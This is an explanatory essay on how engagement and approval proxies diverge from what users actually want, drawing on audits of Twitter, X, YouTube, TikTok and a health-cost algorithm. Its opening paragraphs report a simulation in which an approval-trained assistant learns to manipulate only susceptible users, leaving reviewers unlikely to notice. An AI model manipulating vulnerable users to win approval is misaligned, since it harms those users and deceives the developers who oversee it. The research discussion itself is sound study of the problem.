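An assistant that cannot tell its users apart gets the most approval by being honest. If it can tell them apart, it gains another 0.6 points by manipulating the few who are susceptible. The developers would see a slight improvement in average approval, and a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, would have a 13% chance of reading none with a susceptible user.

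This is a more serious form of the problem of Ben, who replies to posts that infuriate him. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has more information for recognising susceptible users. It could use that information to give them more careful answers, but an objective based only on approval doesn't reward it for doing so.

Williams and Carroll also tried doing further safety training and using another language model to filter out problematic answers during training. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others. The simulations show that this kind of training can produce targeted behaviour, but they do not measure how often it does so in products. Real users may give feedback too rarely or too inconsistently for a model to learn such fine distinctions.

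### Which gaps a later measurement would close

In HeartSteps, the proxy diverged from the outcome mainly because it was measured over too short a period. The half-hour step count could mislead without anyone misjudging anything, because the drawback of a prompt appeared only in later weeks. Measuring later is therefore the right remedy, but it requires many more participants. To distinguish an effect of 69 from zero, the confidence interval would have to shrink from 176 on either side to less than 69. That requires about six and a half times as many participants, or 240 to 290 people, depending on whether the calculation starts from the 37 participants that Liao and colleagues count in the first trial or the 44 in its published results.

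In the tutoring trial, testing pupils without the chatbot mattered more than testing them later. An unaided test revealed the loss within the term, whereas a practice score collected a month later with the chatbot still on would have had the same fault as the earlier practice scores. The pupils' misplaced optimism would have made the gap between their practice scores and their unaided performance harder for them to notice, but it did not cause the gap.

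A flattering answer can change the judgement that the person uses to rate it. A later rating can still help if events correct the person in the meantime. For example, someone who refused to apologise may regret the advice a year later, after losing a friend. But someone who only becomes surer of being right will give the same high rating next week, and collecting more ratings of this kind will make the average more precise without correcting the error. Developers need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a check of the facts or the opinion of someone who has heard both sides of the quarrel. This evidence is about as hard to collect as the target outcomes in a feed, and for most conversations nobody collects it.

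## Audits of deployed systems

Auditors record what a live system selects for people, without changing the system. They compare the selection with a baseline, such as a reverse-chronological feed, to see what the ranking adds. They also compare it with a separate measure of the target outcome, such as survey answers or medical records, to see whether the addition benefits anyone. The baseline alone is not enough, because a feed may contain more angry posts than its baseline simply when its readers want them.

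### Twitter's ranking and its users' answers

Milli and colleagues made both comparisons in their audit of Twitter. They gathered data over 17 days in February 2023 and published the final results in 2025. A browser extension copied the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had ranked for each participant, covering the screen so that the participant didn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed.

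Participants then rated all the posts from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and whether the post was about a political or social issue. If it was, they also judged its leaning, whether it attacked the author's political opponents, and how it made them feel about each side. For every post, they said whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter. Each of the 806 participants could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

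The table shows how the algorithm's feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. A dash marks a comparison that the researchers did not make for political posts alone.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 | – |
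| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Overall, participants said they wanted the algorithm's posts more than the newest ones, but the difference was tiny. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the algorithm also makes people spend more time on the platform, so for the feed as a whole it increased both the proxy (time spent) and the outcome (stated preference).

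Participants wanted the political posts chosen by the algorithm less than those in the chronological feed. This suggests a divergence, but Twitter's tests measured time on the whole platform, so nobody can tell from them whether these posts helped to keep people there.

Milli and colleagues hypothesised that the algorithm's posts would leave readers happier and less angry, because a company that keeps whatever brings users back should end up promoting pleasant feelings. Readers did feel slightly happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. This hypothesis was the only one of the five that the data did not support.

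The figures understate some differences because the two feeds shared an average of 2.35 of their ten posts, and a shared post cannot contribute to a difference between them. Among the posts that appeared in only one feed, the gap in expressed anger was therefore about 0.6 standard deviations.

The hostility figure depends on both how much of a feed is political and how hostile the political posts are, because Milli and colleagues scored every non-political post as zero. Suppose two posts in ten are political and half of those are hostile, so that 10% of the feed is hostile. An algorithm that shows four political posts in ten, half of them hostile, doubles this to 20%, though the political posts are no more hostile on average. Anger also rose among political posts alone, so the algorithm probably did select angrier ones, but the figure of 0.24 is not enough to establish that.

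### A feed built from stated preferences

The researchers also used the survey answers to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. A post scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The simulated feed contained the ten highest-scoring posts out of about 18 distinct posts, with ties broken at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. Hostility fell mainly because the feed contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A Democrat, for example, might say no to a Republican's insults and yes to a Democrat's.

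Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the algorithm's feed. A company that used the number of hostile posts as a proxy for polarisation would therefore have recorded an improvement that its users' answers did not confirm.

This pattern may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and others. In that research, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it.

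Many posts in the simulated feed had the same score because there were only three possible answers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more posts from their own side.

The small pool of posts limits what the simulation can show. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them, so civil posts from the other side may have been too rare for participants to choose. A platform could draw on a far larger pool, but it would have to predict most of the answers.

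### Stated values and amplified posts on X

The press reports about outrage on X came from *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which measured the outcome by comparing posts with people's general values instead of asking about each post. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as caring and tradition. A language model then labelled the values that each post expressed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in X's algorithmic "For You" feed.

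They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What the algorithm amplified, in a repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
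| What users thought it amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Across all users, the correlation between how much a value mattered to the user and how much the algorithm amplified it was weak, at −0.15. By a standard approximation, the algorithm gave the bigger boost to the value that mattered less to the user in about 55% of pairs of the 19 values, compared with 50% by chance. In about 60% of pairs, followed accounts expressed the more important value more often.

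The negative figure describes how the ranking changes the mix of posts, not how well the resulting feed matches the person's values. Suppose 30% of the posts from the accounts someone follows express caring, their most important value, and 10% express tradition, their least important. If the ranking changes these shares to 27% and 13%, it has favoured the wrong value, but the feed still fits the person fairly well.

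The calculation also appears to use the same amplification estimates for everyone. If so, the result shows that X's ranking generally slanted towards posts that express tradition, security and obedience to rules, and away from posts that express caring. That suits some users less than others, but it doesn't show that X misjudged any particular person. Given the repeat study, the slant probably ran against Democrats' values and was roughly neutral for Republicans'.

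Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, yet the weights X published in 2023 counted one reply as much as 27 likes. If every other action had been a like, replies would have carried about two-thirds of the total weight. A user like Ben, the invented reader who replies to posts that infuriate him, could therefore keep being shown more of them.

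There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Epstein and colleagues had value labels for 961 actions by 149 people. At a reply rate of 6.8%, that includes about 65 replies, divided between supporters of different parties. They describe their findings as consistent with the explanation and call for a causal test with more data.

*How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, an article from Stanford, where most of the team worked, claims that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they find agreeable. The figures for likes and reposts, which made up more than 90% of the actions, show the opposite.

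Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has supported the explanation. According to 404 Media, he wrote that the model's predictions of replies had been the largest reason people saw ragebait, and that X knew angry replies were causing this. He also said that in July 2026 X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that ragebait then fell to about a tenth of its previous level. Nobody outside X appears to have checked that figure.

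### Finding out why two feeds differ

Outsiders who find a difference between two feeds usually have to guess at its cause. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the Twitter audit's data by account. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones did, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. This extra gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk had replied to it or reposted it. An algorithm that rewarded agitation could have produced the apparent political bias without any information about politics.

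This doesn't rule out a political bias. If Musk mostly replied to right-leaning accounts, and the ranking favoured whoever he replied to, the algorithm would have helped those accounts indirectly. Statistically adjusting for Musk's attention would then hide the bias.

In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the algorithmic feeds of 179. Engagement may explain part of the difference. However, Milli and colleagues cite a report in the newsletter Platformer, published three days after their data collection began, that Musk had created a special system for showing people his posts first. He appears to have denied it. If the system existed, a comparison of the two feeds would include its effect in the estimated effect of engagement ranking.

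Some auditors try to work out how much of a skew in recommendations could be explained by engagement alone. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) describes an audit in which automated accounts received more Republican content. The researchers modelled what TikTok would recommend if it relied only on public figures, such as a video's views, likes, comments and shares, then compared the predictions with the real recommendations. A gap between the two would suggest a cause other than the public figures, but that cause could still be engagement, because TikTok also has private records, such as how long each viewer watched.

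### Predicting the cost of care instead of the need for it

Auditors can identify the cause more reliably when they have a system's inputs and objective as well as its choices. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used all three to audit software that US health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates at the time, health systems used such tools on about 200 million people a year. The extra help was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

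The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Patients with the same score could therefore have different needs, and Black patients had to be sicker to be selected automatically.

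Average spending shows how this happened. Across the sample, Black patients averaged 1.90 active illnesses and $8,442 a year in care costs, or about $4,400 per illness. White patients averaged 1.20 illnesses and $7,540, or about $6,300 per illness. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending on Black patients to unequal access to care. At these rates, four illnesses would cost about $17,800 in a Black patient and $25,100 in a White patient, so a cut-off of $20,000 would admit only the White patient.

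This is an error of objective, in the terms used for feeds, because the software could predict the costs of two equally ill patients perfectly and still pass over one of them.

The researchers also used a simulation to estimate who would have received help without the bias, according to a summary by NIHCM, a US health care foundation. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

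Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new training label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80% by one measure.

The new label's success partly reflects how the researchers tested it. They judged the alternatives by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score, and the new label included the number of chronic conditions. The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. It is still much closer to health needs than cost is, and it was available in the same records.

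More data about patients would not necessarily have corrected the original software. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the case to examine the choice of risk factors. In an invented example, two patients are equally ill, but one lives two hours from the nearest hospital and so receives less care. Software that uses only data on their illnesses gives them the same score. If its makers add the distance to the hospital, the software predicts costs more accurately and ranks the distant patient lower.

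### Separating YouTube's influence from viewers' choices

Unlike patients given a risk score, YouTube viewers make choices, so what they watch reflects their own tastes as well as the site's recommendations. Critics often claimed that the recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" towards extreme political content. Milli and colleagues point to later studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. Viewers' own demand might explain what they watched in these cases.

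Most early audits could not distinguish the two explanations. *Systematic review*, a 2022 review of research on YouTube and problematic content, found that the studies mostly ignored personalisation. Many used a program that started from a chosen video and followed recommendations at random. If one recommendation in 20 leads to an extreme channel, such a program has a 64% chance of reaching one within 20 clicks, even though a person who never clicks on those recommendations would not reach one that way. Only two of the most recent studies in the review used a browser plug-in to follow real viewers.

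In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used "counterfactual bots" to estimate what a recommender adds beyond a user's own preferences. According to Efstratiou and colleagues, the method compares two automated accounts, one that behaves like a real user and one that follows recommendations at random.

Suppose both accounts start with the same viewing history. Over the next 100 videos, the account that copies the real viewer watches 30 highly partisan ones, while the account that follows recommendations watches 20. This viewer would therefore have watched fewer partisan videos by following YouTube's recommendations, whereas an auditor who saw only the first account might blame YouTube for all 30. But the comparison does not rule out that YouTube helped form the viewer's tastes, because earlier recommendations may have shaped the accounts' shared viewing history.

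Automated accounts also let researchers control a viewing history completely. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) reports an audit with 360 of them, in six equal groups whose viewing ranged from far left to far right. Each used a new Google account, so no earlier activity could affect its recommendations. The audit is good evidence of which way recommendations lean, but it cannot show whether they differ from what viewers want, because automated accounts have no preferences. All 360 accounts were also set up as men in their thirties.

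*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose up to five videos in one sitting from recommendations based on YouTube's own. After each video, one group saw three options from the same political side as that video and one from the other, while a second group saw two from each. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on polarisation.

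That is evidence against the idea that a single evening on YouTube changes people's politics. It is weak evidence about the invented reader who becomes a football fan after ten days of rumours, because the experiment's five videos are far fewer than most regular viewers watch in ten days. The experiment also measured political attitudes, and someone's taste in videos could change without their politics changing.

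### Short-lived reactions and willing participants

The Twitter audit has a similar limit. Its participants reported how they felt about the other political side immediately after reading each post, and the feeling may have faded within minutes. The Facebook and Instagram experiment during the 2020 election measured polarisation over a longer period and found no detectable effect of the ranking. Both results could be right if many small reactions fade without adding up, but the differences in platform and year might also explain why the results differ.

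Milli and colleagues add that the algorithm may already have led people to write angrier posts, which would also appear in the chronological baseline. If so, the measured gap between the feeds is smaller than the algorithm's full effect.

Audits that rely on browser extensions also depend on people who agree to let researchers read their feeds. In the Twitter audit, participants consented 2,504 times, but only 69% of these led to usable answers. In the rest, participants dropped out, had technical problems or failed attention checks. Of the final participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

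Such differences can change an average considerably. Given the party figures from the main study of X, a sample of three-quarters Democrats and one-quarter Republicans would give an average correlation of −0.18 between users' values and what the algorithm amplified. Reversing the proportions would give −0.09. Quotas can correct for party or age, but not for traits that nobody recorded. For example, people who distrust a platform may be more willing to help researchers inspect it, and also more likely to say they don't want what it shows them.

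Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by using hospital records, which covered patients whether or not they would have volunteered for a study. A social media company could likewise include all its users by analysing its own logs, but it would still have to ask people whether they wanted what they saw.

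## What users say: surveys and interviews

Companies and researchers can use survey answers to check whether a proxy still tracks what people want, or to replace part of the proxy in the ranking. Neither is the usual practice. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), most evaluations of recommenders treat users' behaviour as a true measure of their satisfaction.

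### Young adults and the news they want

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 want from a news feed with what they react to. Each participant had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided 10 coins among them, giving more to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed. Half of the posts came from low-quality sources, such as a conspiracy page. Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but did not react to them significantly more often.

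Twenty participants then took part in an hour-long interview. Each chose a fictional user, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old, and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts, discarding any they thought unsuitable. Eleven mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a guiding value, and five mentioned entertainment. The researchers compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement on Facebook. The feeds resembled that ranking less than random orderings did, so participants tended to move the most engaging posts down.

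The young adults' feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. By contrast, posts from the reader's political opponents became rarer in the feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from Twitter users' stated preferences. The results may differ because the Twitter users judged single posts for themselves, whereas the young adults designed a whole feed for someone else, from a pool that the researchers had deliberately balanced.

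### What the interviews can establish

The interviews can't be used to estimate how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people without one. Going by their recruitment figures, 34 of the 38 people they tested had a gap, but the criterion was easy to meet. Participants qualified if they reacted to a low-quality post and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. They had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so someone with no strong views could give a low-quality post one coin and qualify.

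How the participants were recruited further limits the conclusions. The researchers found them all on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and selected people who spent more than six hours a week working there. Another 13 people qualified but declined the interview or never had one.

Participants mostly preferred the feeds they had designed to the engagement ranking. This is weak evidence that they would prefer such a feed in daily use, since people tend to like what they have made and the engagement ranking was not personalised for anyone. Designing for a fictional user reduced participants' temptation to flatter themselves, but their feeds therefore reflect what they thought somebody else should see.

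Four of the 20 participants built feeds that resembled the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but did not know which news sources were reliable, so they chose attention-grabbing posts. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the share of young adults who would build such a feed could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The mistake matters more than its frequency, because it shows that people can want accurate news without being able to recognise it. A survey that asks readers whether a post is accurate would record such mistakes as preferences.

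### Asking about relevance and asking about regret

A survey's result also depends on the question. Suppose two people both say that eight in ten of the videos they saw were relevant. One stopped after ten videos, and the other kept watching until three in the morning and was exhausted at work. Both would count as satisfied in a survey about relevance, and only a question about regret would distinguish them.

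Asking users about regret can also mislead, because someone might regret an evening of scrolling and still value one video they saw, such as one that led them to seek a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Much of the research on adults with ADHD and short videos concerns sleep and attention problems. *I've Become More Myself* reports a more mixed picture from interviews with 32 adults with ADHD. They had found communities of other people with ADHD through the videos, which affected how they understood themselves, their emotional wellbeing and their relationships. The interviews had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether people with ADHD regret more of their viewing than others do, or benefit more from it.

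People can report regret only if someone asks them, which interrupts what they are doing. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes an attempt to use people's circumstances and smartwatch readings to predict which phone sessions they would regret. The study monitored 12 apps and analysed data from 21 people, mostly undergraduates, two of whom had no usable smartwatch data. A sample that small can suggest patterns worth testing, but a company could not assume they hold for other users.

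### From a survey answer to a ranking score

To put survey answers into the ranking, a company first shows a short question, such as "Was this post worth your time?", with a small random sample of posts. It then trains a model on the answers to predict how likely any reader is to say yes to any post. Finally, it adds the prediction to the score, including for readers who have never answered:

score = engagement score + w × P(reader would say "worth my time")

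Here w is the weight given to the predicted answer in the ranking. In the invented example with two posts, a weight of 10 on replies gave post A a score of 0.20 and post B a score of 0.52. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that the reader would call A worth their time and a 30% chance for B. A's engagement score is 0.32 lower than B's, but its predicted answer is 0.4 higher, so A ranks first once w is above 0.8.

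When a survey asks about one post, the answer can be attributed to that post rather than to a month of scrolling. But each user answers rarely. If a company asks each of 10 million users one question a month and 5% reply, it gets 500,000 answers a month, which is plenty for training a model. The average user answers only once every 20 months, so the model has to infer most people's answers from those of others who behave similarly.

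This inference may fail for Ben, the invented reader who replies to posts that infuriate him. If four out of five people who reply to a post found it worth their time, a model that relies heavily on replies will predict about an 80% chance that Ben found an infuriating post worth his. The survey term would then push infuriating posts further up his feed. To avoid this, the model needs survey answers from Ben, from people like him, or about posts of that kind.

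### Why a survey answer is another proxy

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't. Suppose half of all posts are worth the reader's time, but readers answer 3% of questions when they are pleased and 1% when they are not. The survey will show that 75% of posts were worth it, and surveying more people won't correct the error. Counting each "no" three times would, but the company doesn't know to do this because it doesn't know how many of the people who ignored the question were pleased. It could find out by paying a random group of users to answer every time.

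Answers can also describe the person someone would like to be, as with the unwatched DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that people may also misrepresent their views to get better recommendations. For example, a cookery fan who realises that the answers affect the feed might call every other kind of post a waste of time.

Questions about single posts don't capture what people want from a feed as a whole. A reader might give each election post an 80% chance of being worth their time and every other post a 70% chance. A system that adds up scores post by post would fill the feed with election posts, though the reader might want only three of them a day. Kim and colleagues found that their participants weighed the balance of the whole feed, and recommend that systems collect preferences at that level too.

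Ranking by predicted answers also tends to favour posts whose predictions are too high by chance, and authors may learn which phrases make a post look worthwhile. The company can measure this by surveying readers about the top-ranked posts. If the model predicted 80% approval for them and only 65% of readers approve, the ranking has been selecting for the model's errors. New answers will help correct those predictions, but they will not correct for aspirational answers.

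### Combining signals with different errors

The best reply to these objections is that a flawed survey can still correct flawed engagement data if their errors differ. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for three videos.

| Video | Engagement | Survey answer | Sum | True value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 9 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Economics lecture | 2 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
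| Cookery lesson | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 |

Ranking by engagement alone puts the gossip video first, and ranking by the survey alone puts the lecture first, because people feel they ought to watch it. Adding the two scores puts the cookery lesson first. This works even if neither signal is accurate, as long as they overrate different things.

In the earlier example of selection on noise, the top-scoring post out of 1,000 was worth 2.3 on average. If posts are scored by the average of that proxy and a second one, equally noisy but with independent errors, the top post is worth 2.6 on average. If the two proxies' errors have a correlation of 0.9, its average value stays at about 2.3.

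The choice of a second signal therefore matters as much as its accuracy. If a chat assistant's flattery raises both ratings and return visits, combining the two would add little information. Two signals also cannot correct for an outcome that neither covers, such as lost sleep that viewers do not connect with their viewing.

### Instructions in the user's own words

Some platforms now let people say in advance what they want to see. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests and give feedback in their own words, which a language model interprets. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, reports Meta's claim that recommendations can change within the same session, and adds that the system combines the instructions with its existing signals. TikTok offers topic settings and keyword filters, but says the topic settings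 do not remove a subject entirely.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American YouTube users. About half knew that they could delete a video from their watch history, and about 54% of those asked whether they had done so said yes. If the researchers put that question only to people who knew of the feature, little more than a quarter of all respondents had ever used it.

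A setting may make users feel in control without changing much, so their impressions cannot establish that it works. *Compass* (2026), a paper on aligning feeds through reflections people make while using them, cites a 2018 study of such placebo effects.

A user's instruction can also conflict with what they do next. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. Suppose the person asks the system to stop, and it treats the request as one signal among many. If the request lowers the topic's score by 1 and each video watched to the end raises it by 0.2, watching five videos cancels the request.

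Some subjects may be harder to remove from a feed than others. In a Washington Post analysis of TikTok, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), undoing the effect of watching one full video took an average of 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health. If these effects add up, someone who watches more than 31% of the mental health videos they see will get more of them, compared with 43% for cats. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its recommendations work.

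Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a request to "show less" could adapt to later behaviour. He also wants platforms to say what will replace the removed content, and auditors to test whether an excluded topic returns early. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors already recommend that feedback have lasting effects.

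This proposal settles who decides, but it does not show what the person wants. Someone who watches an illness video after excluding the subject may have given in to an impulse they wanted help resisting, or may have just received a diagnosis of their own, and the log would be the same in both cases. Giving priority to the instruction is still the better default for an explicit exclusion, because a person who has changed their mind can lift it once, whereas someone whose exclusion keeps losing its effect has to resist every video. This default makes less sense for a vague request written months earlier, which the language model may have misunderstood and the user may have forgotten.

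### From satisfied preferences to welfare

Better surveys would give companies better evidence of what people prefer. But in *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) dispute the common justification for recommenders, which is that they improve people's welfare by estimating and satisfying their preferences. They argue that this justification is defective because the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that research in behavioural science and philosophy has since contradicted.

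The justification infers that a choice reveals a preference, and that satisfying the preference makes the person better off. Surveys can improve on the first inference by asking people directly, but they do not support the second. Someone may sincerely want videos about a useless cure, even after reflection, and say so in every survey, yet be worse off for getting them. Satisfying a wish is an even weaker sign of benefit if the feed created the wish, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

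A defender of surveys can answer that many decisions do not require a complete theory of welfare. If a new ranking leaves people less happy, less healthy and more regretful, it is worse under almost any theory. The criticism matters most when the measures conflict, for example when readers enjoy a feed more but learn less from it. The company then has to decide which measure counts, and it cannot settle that by surveying preferences. Khosrowi and Beck call for an interdisciplinary research programme to develop the missing theory.

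### An argument against maximising any fixed proxy

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts that proxies distort what people value but does not think this alone makes them bad, since nobody can write down everything that matters. He asks when maximising a proxy leads to a worse outcome, starting from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which full optimisation pushes every omitted attribute to its minimum.

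He has two objections to their compactness condition. It guarantees a loss only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, so it does not show that a given system will do harm. It also rules out any scale of value with a worst possible level, although a proxy can fail on such a scale too.

Neth's replacement condition, "Actual Balance", requires that some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If both are true, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start. The condition requires only a judgement of which states are better, not by how much.

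The invented feed with four attributes illustrates the condition. Its total utility started at 18.2, but with well-being at zero the other three attributes could total at most 17.3, so the condition holds and full optimisation does harm. The badly made feed, which scored 3 on every attribute, started at 12. Its total utility could rise even if well-being fell to zero, so the condition fails for well-being, and it fails for diversity for the same reason.

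Neth also defines two measures of loss:

ideal proxy loss = best possible utility − utility after maximising the proxy

actual proxy loss = utility at the start − utility after maximising the proxy

For the first feed, the ideal loss is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 and the actual loss is 18.2 − 14.1 = 4.1. For the badly made feed, the actual loss is −2.1, which is a gain. The ideal loss is the most that better measurement can be worth. If finding and maximising the true total would use up less than 5.9 units of utility, the company should do that instead of maximising the proxy.

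The argument concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins. Neth accepts that a proxy may be harmless if nobody optimises it too hard. He also considers using several proxies at once, which helps but can still leave something unmeasured. This limits the case for combining surveys with engagement.

In one of Neth's remedies, the designer maximises the best available proxy, stops when things get worse, and then looks for a better one. This requires only an indication of whether true utility is rising or falling, which a survey could give, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's way of updating the proxy requires a ranking of attributes. Neth warns that harm may appear late and that something unrelated may have caused a decline. A platform can deal with the second problem by asking both groups in an A/B test the same questions.

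A company cannot safely use the same survey question both to rank posts and to check the ranking. Once it ranks posts by predicted answers to "Was this post worth your time?", more users may answer yes only because the system and the people writing posts have learned what gets that answer. To check the ranking, the company has to ask a different question, such as whether people regret the previous evening's use, and keep the answers to it out of the ranking model's training data.

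## Company records of objectives that were changed

YouTube, Facebook and OpenAI have each changed an objective after it produced results they did not want, and enough information is public to trace what happened next. Most of the evidence comes from people with something at stake. Companies explain their own changes in blog posts, employees leak documents that worry them, and lawyers choose exhibits that will persuade a jury. A company's statement is better evidence of what it says it wanted than of whether it succeeded. A leaked document can show what someone inside the company believed, but not that the company agreed.

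### YouTube: clicks, watch time and satisfaction

Until 2012, YouTube tuned its search results and suggested videos to increase views. In a post that year, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, the company said it hoped to become the most important media in more people's lives. It acknowledged that the old objective had rewarded videos for attracting clicks even when people then abandoned them, and mentioned "cleavage thumbnails". Views had therefore become a poor sign of interest.

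YouTube switched to watch time in March 2012, and daily views fell by about 20% in one day. Its engineering director, Cristos Goodrow, later called the moment "controversial and terrifying" in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that viewing time per video had risen to 3.95 minutes, from 3.39 in January and 2.96 a year earlier. Total viewing time had still fallen. The two reports are consistent, because if views fall by 20% and each lasts 17% longer, total time falls by about 7%. The change therefore seems to have reduced total watch time at first, and a short A/B test using that measure might have rejected it.

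According to Businessworld, Goodrow later said that most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles had started to disappear, and YouTube's official figures showed watch time growing. The disappearance of misleading videos is better evidence that the change worked, because the change was meant to fix misleading thumbnails. Watch time might have grown anyway, since people were also watching more video elsewhere, including on Facebook.

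Watch time was also flawed because it favoured longer videos. Someone who gives up on a rambling ten-minute video after four minutes adds more to the total than someone who finishes a three-minute guide to fixing a tap. Softpedia noted that YouTube was also steering people towards longer videos, so part of the rise in minutes watched per video may reflect the videos' length rather than their appeal. The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012) reported that in October 2012 YouTube extended the new objective to search and began showing creators how long people watched their videos. This gave creators useful feedback, but it also let them check whether padding a video increased its watch time.

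A spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) said that YouTube had changed its recommendations again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". It measured satisfaction using viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, among other signals. By 2019 it was also using two new metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time", which influenced more than recommendations. Susan Wojcicki, then its chief executive, had written that a few people's bad actions could harm all creators. Executives had also begun to discuss rewarding responsible content.

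Satisfaction and responsibility are different outcomes, since a viewer can be satisfied with a video about a useless cure. The list of signals also omits their weights, so readers cannot tell whether surveys or total time decided most rankings.

### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

In 2017, Facebook's ranking began to count each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported this from leaked documents in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, published in The Washington Post. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like", so it is a stronger sign that a post made an impression.

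CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes internal Facebook charts showing that people were interacting with one another less. It also describes a plan, drawn up quickly in December 2017, to replace the main ranking metric with "meaningful social interactions". The new metric awarded points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and the points also depended on the relationship between the people involved. Facebook launched it in early 2018.

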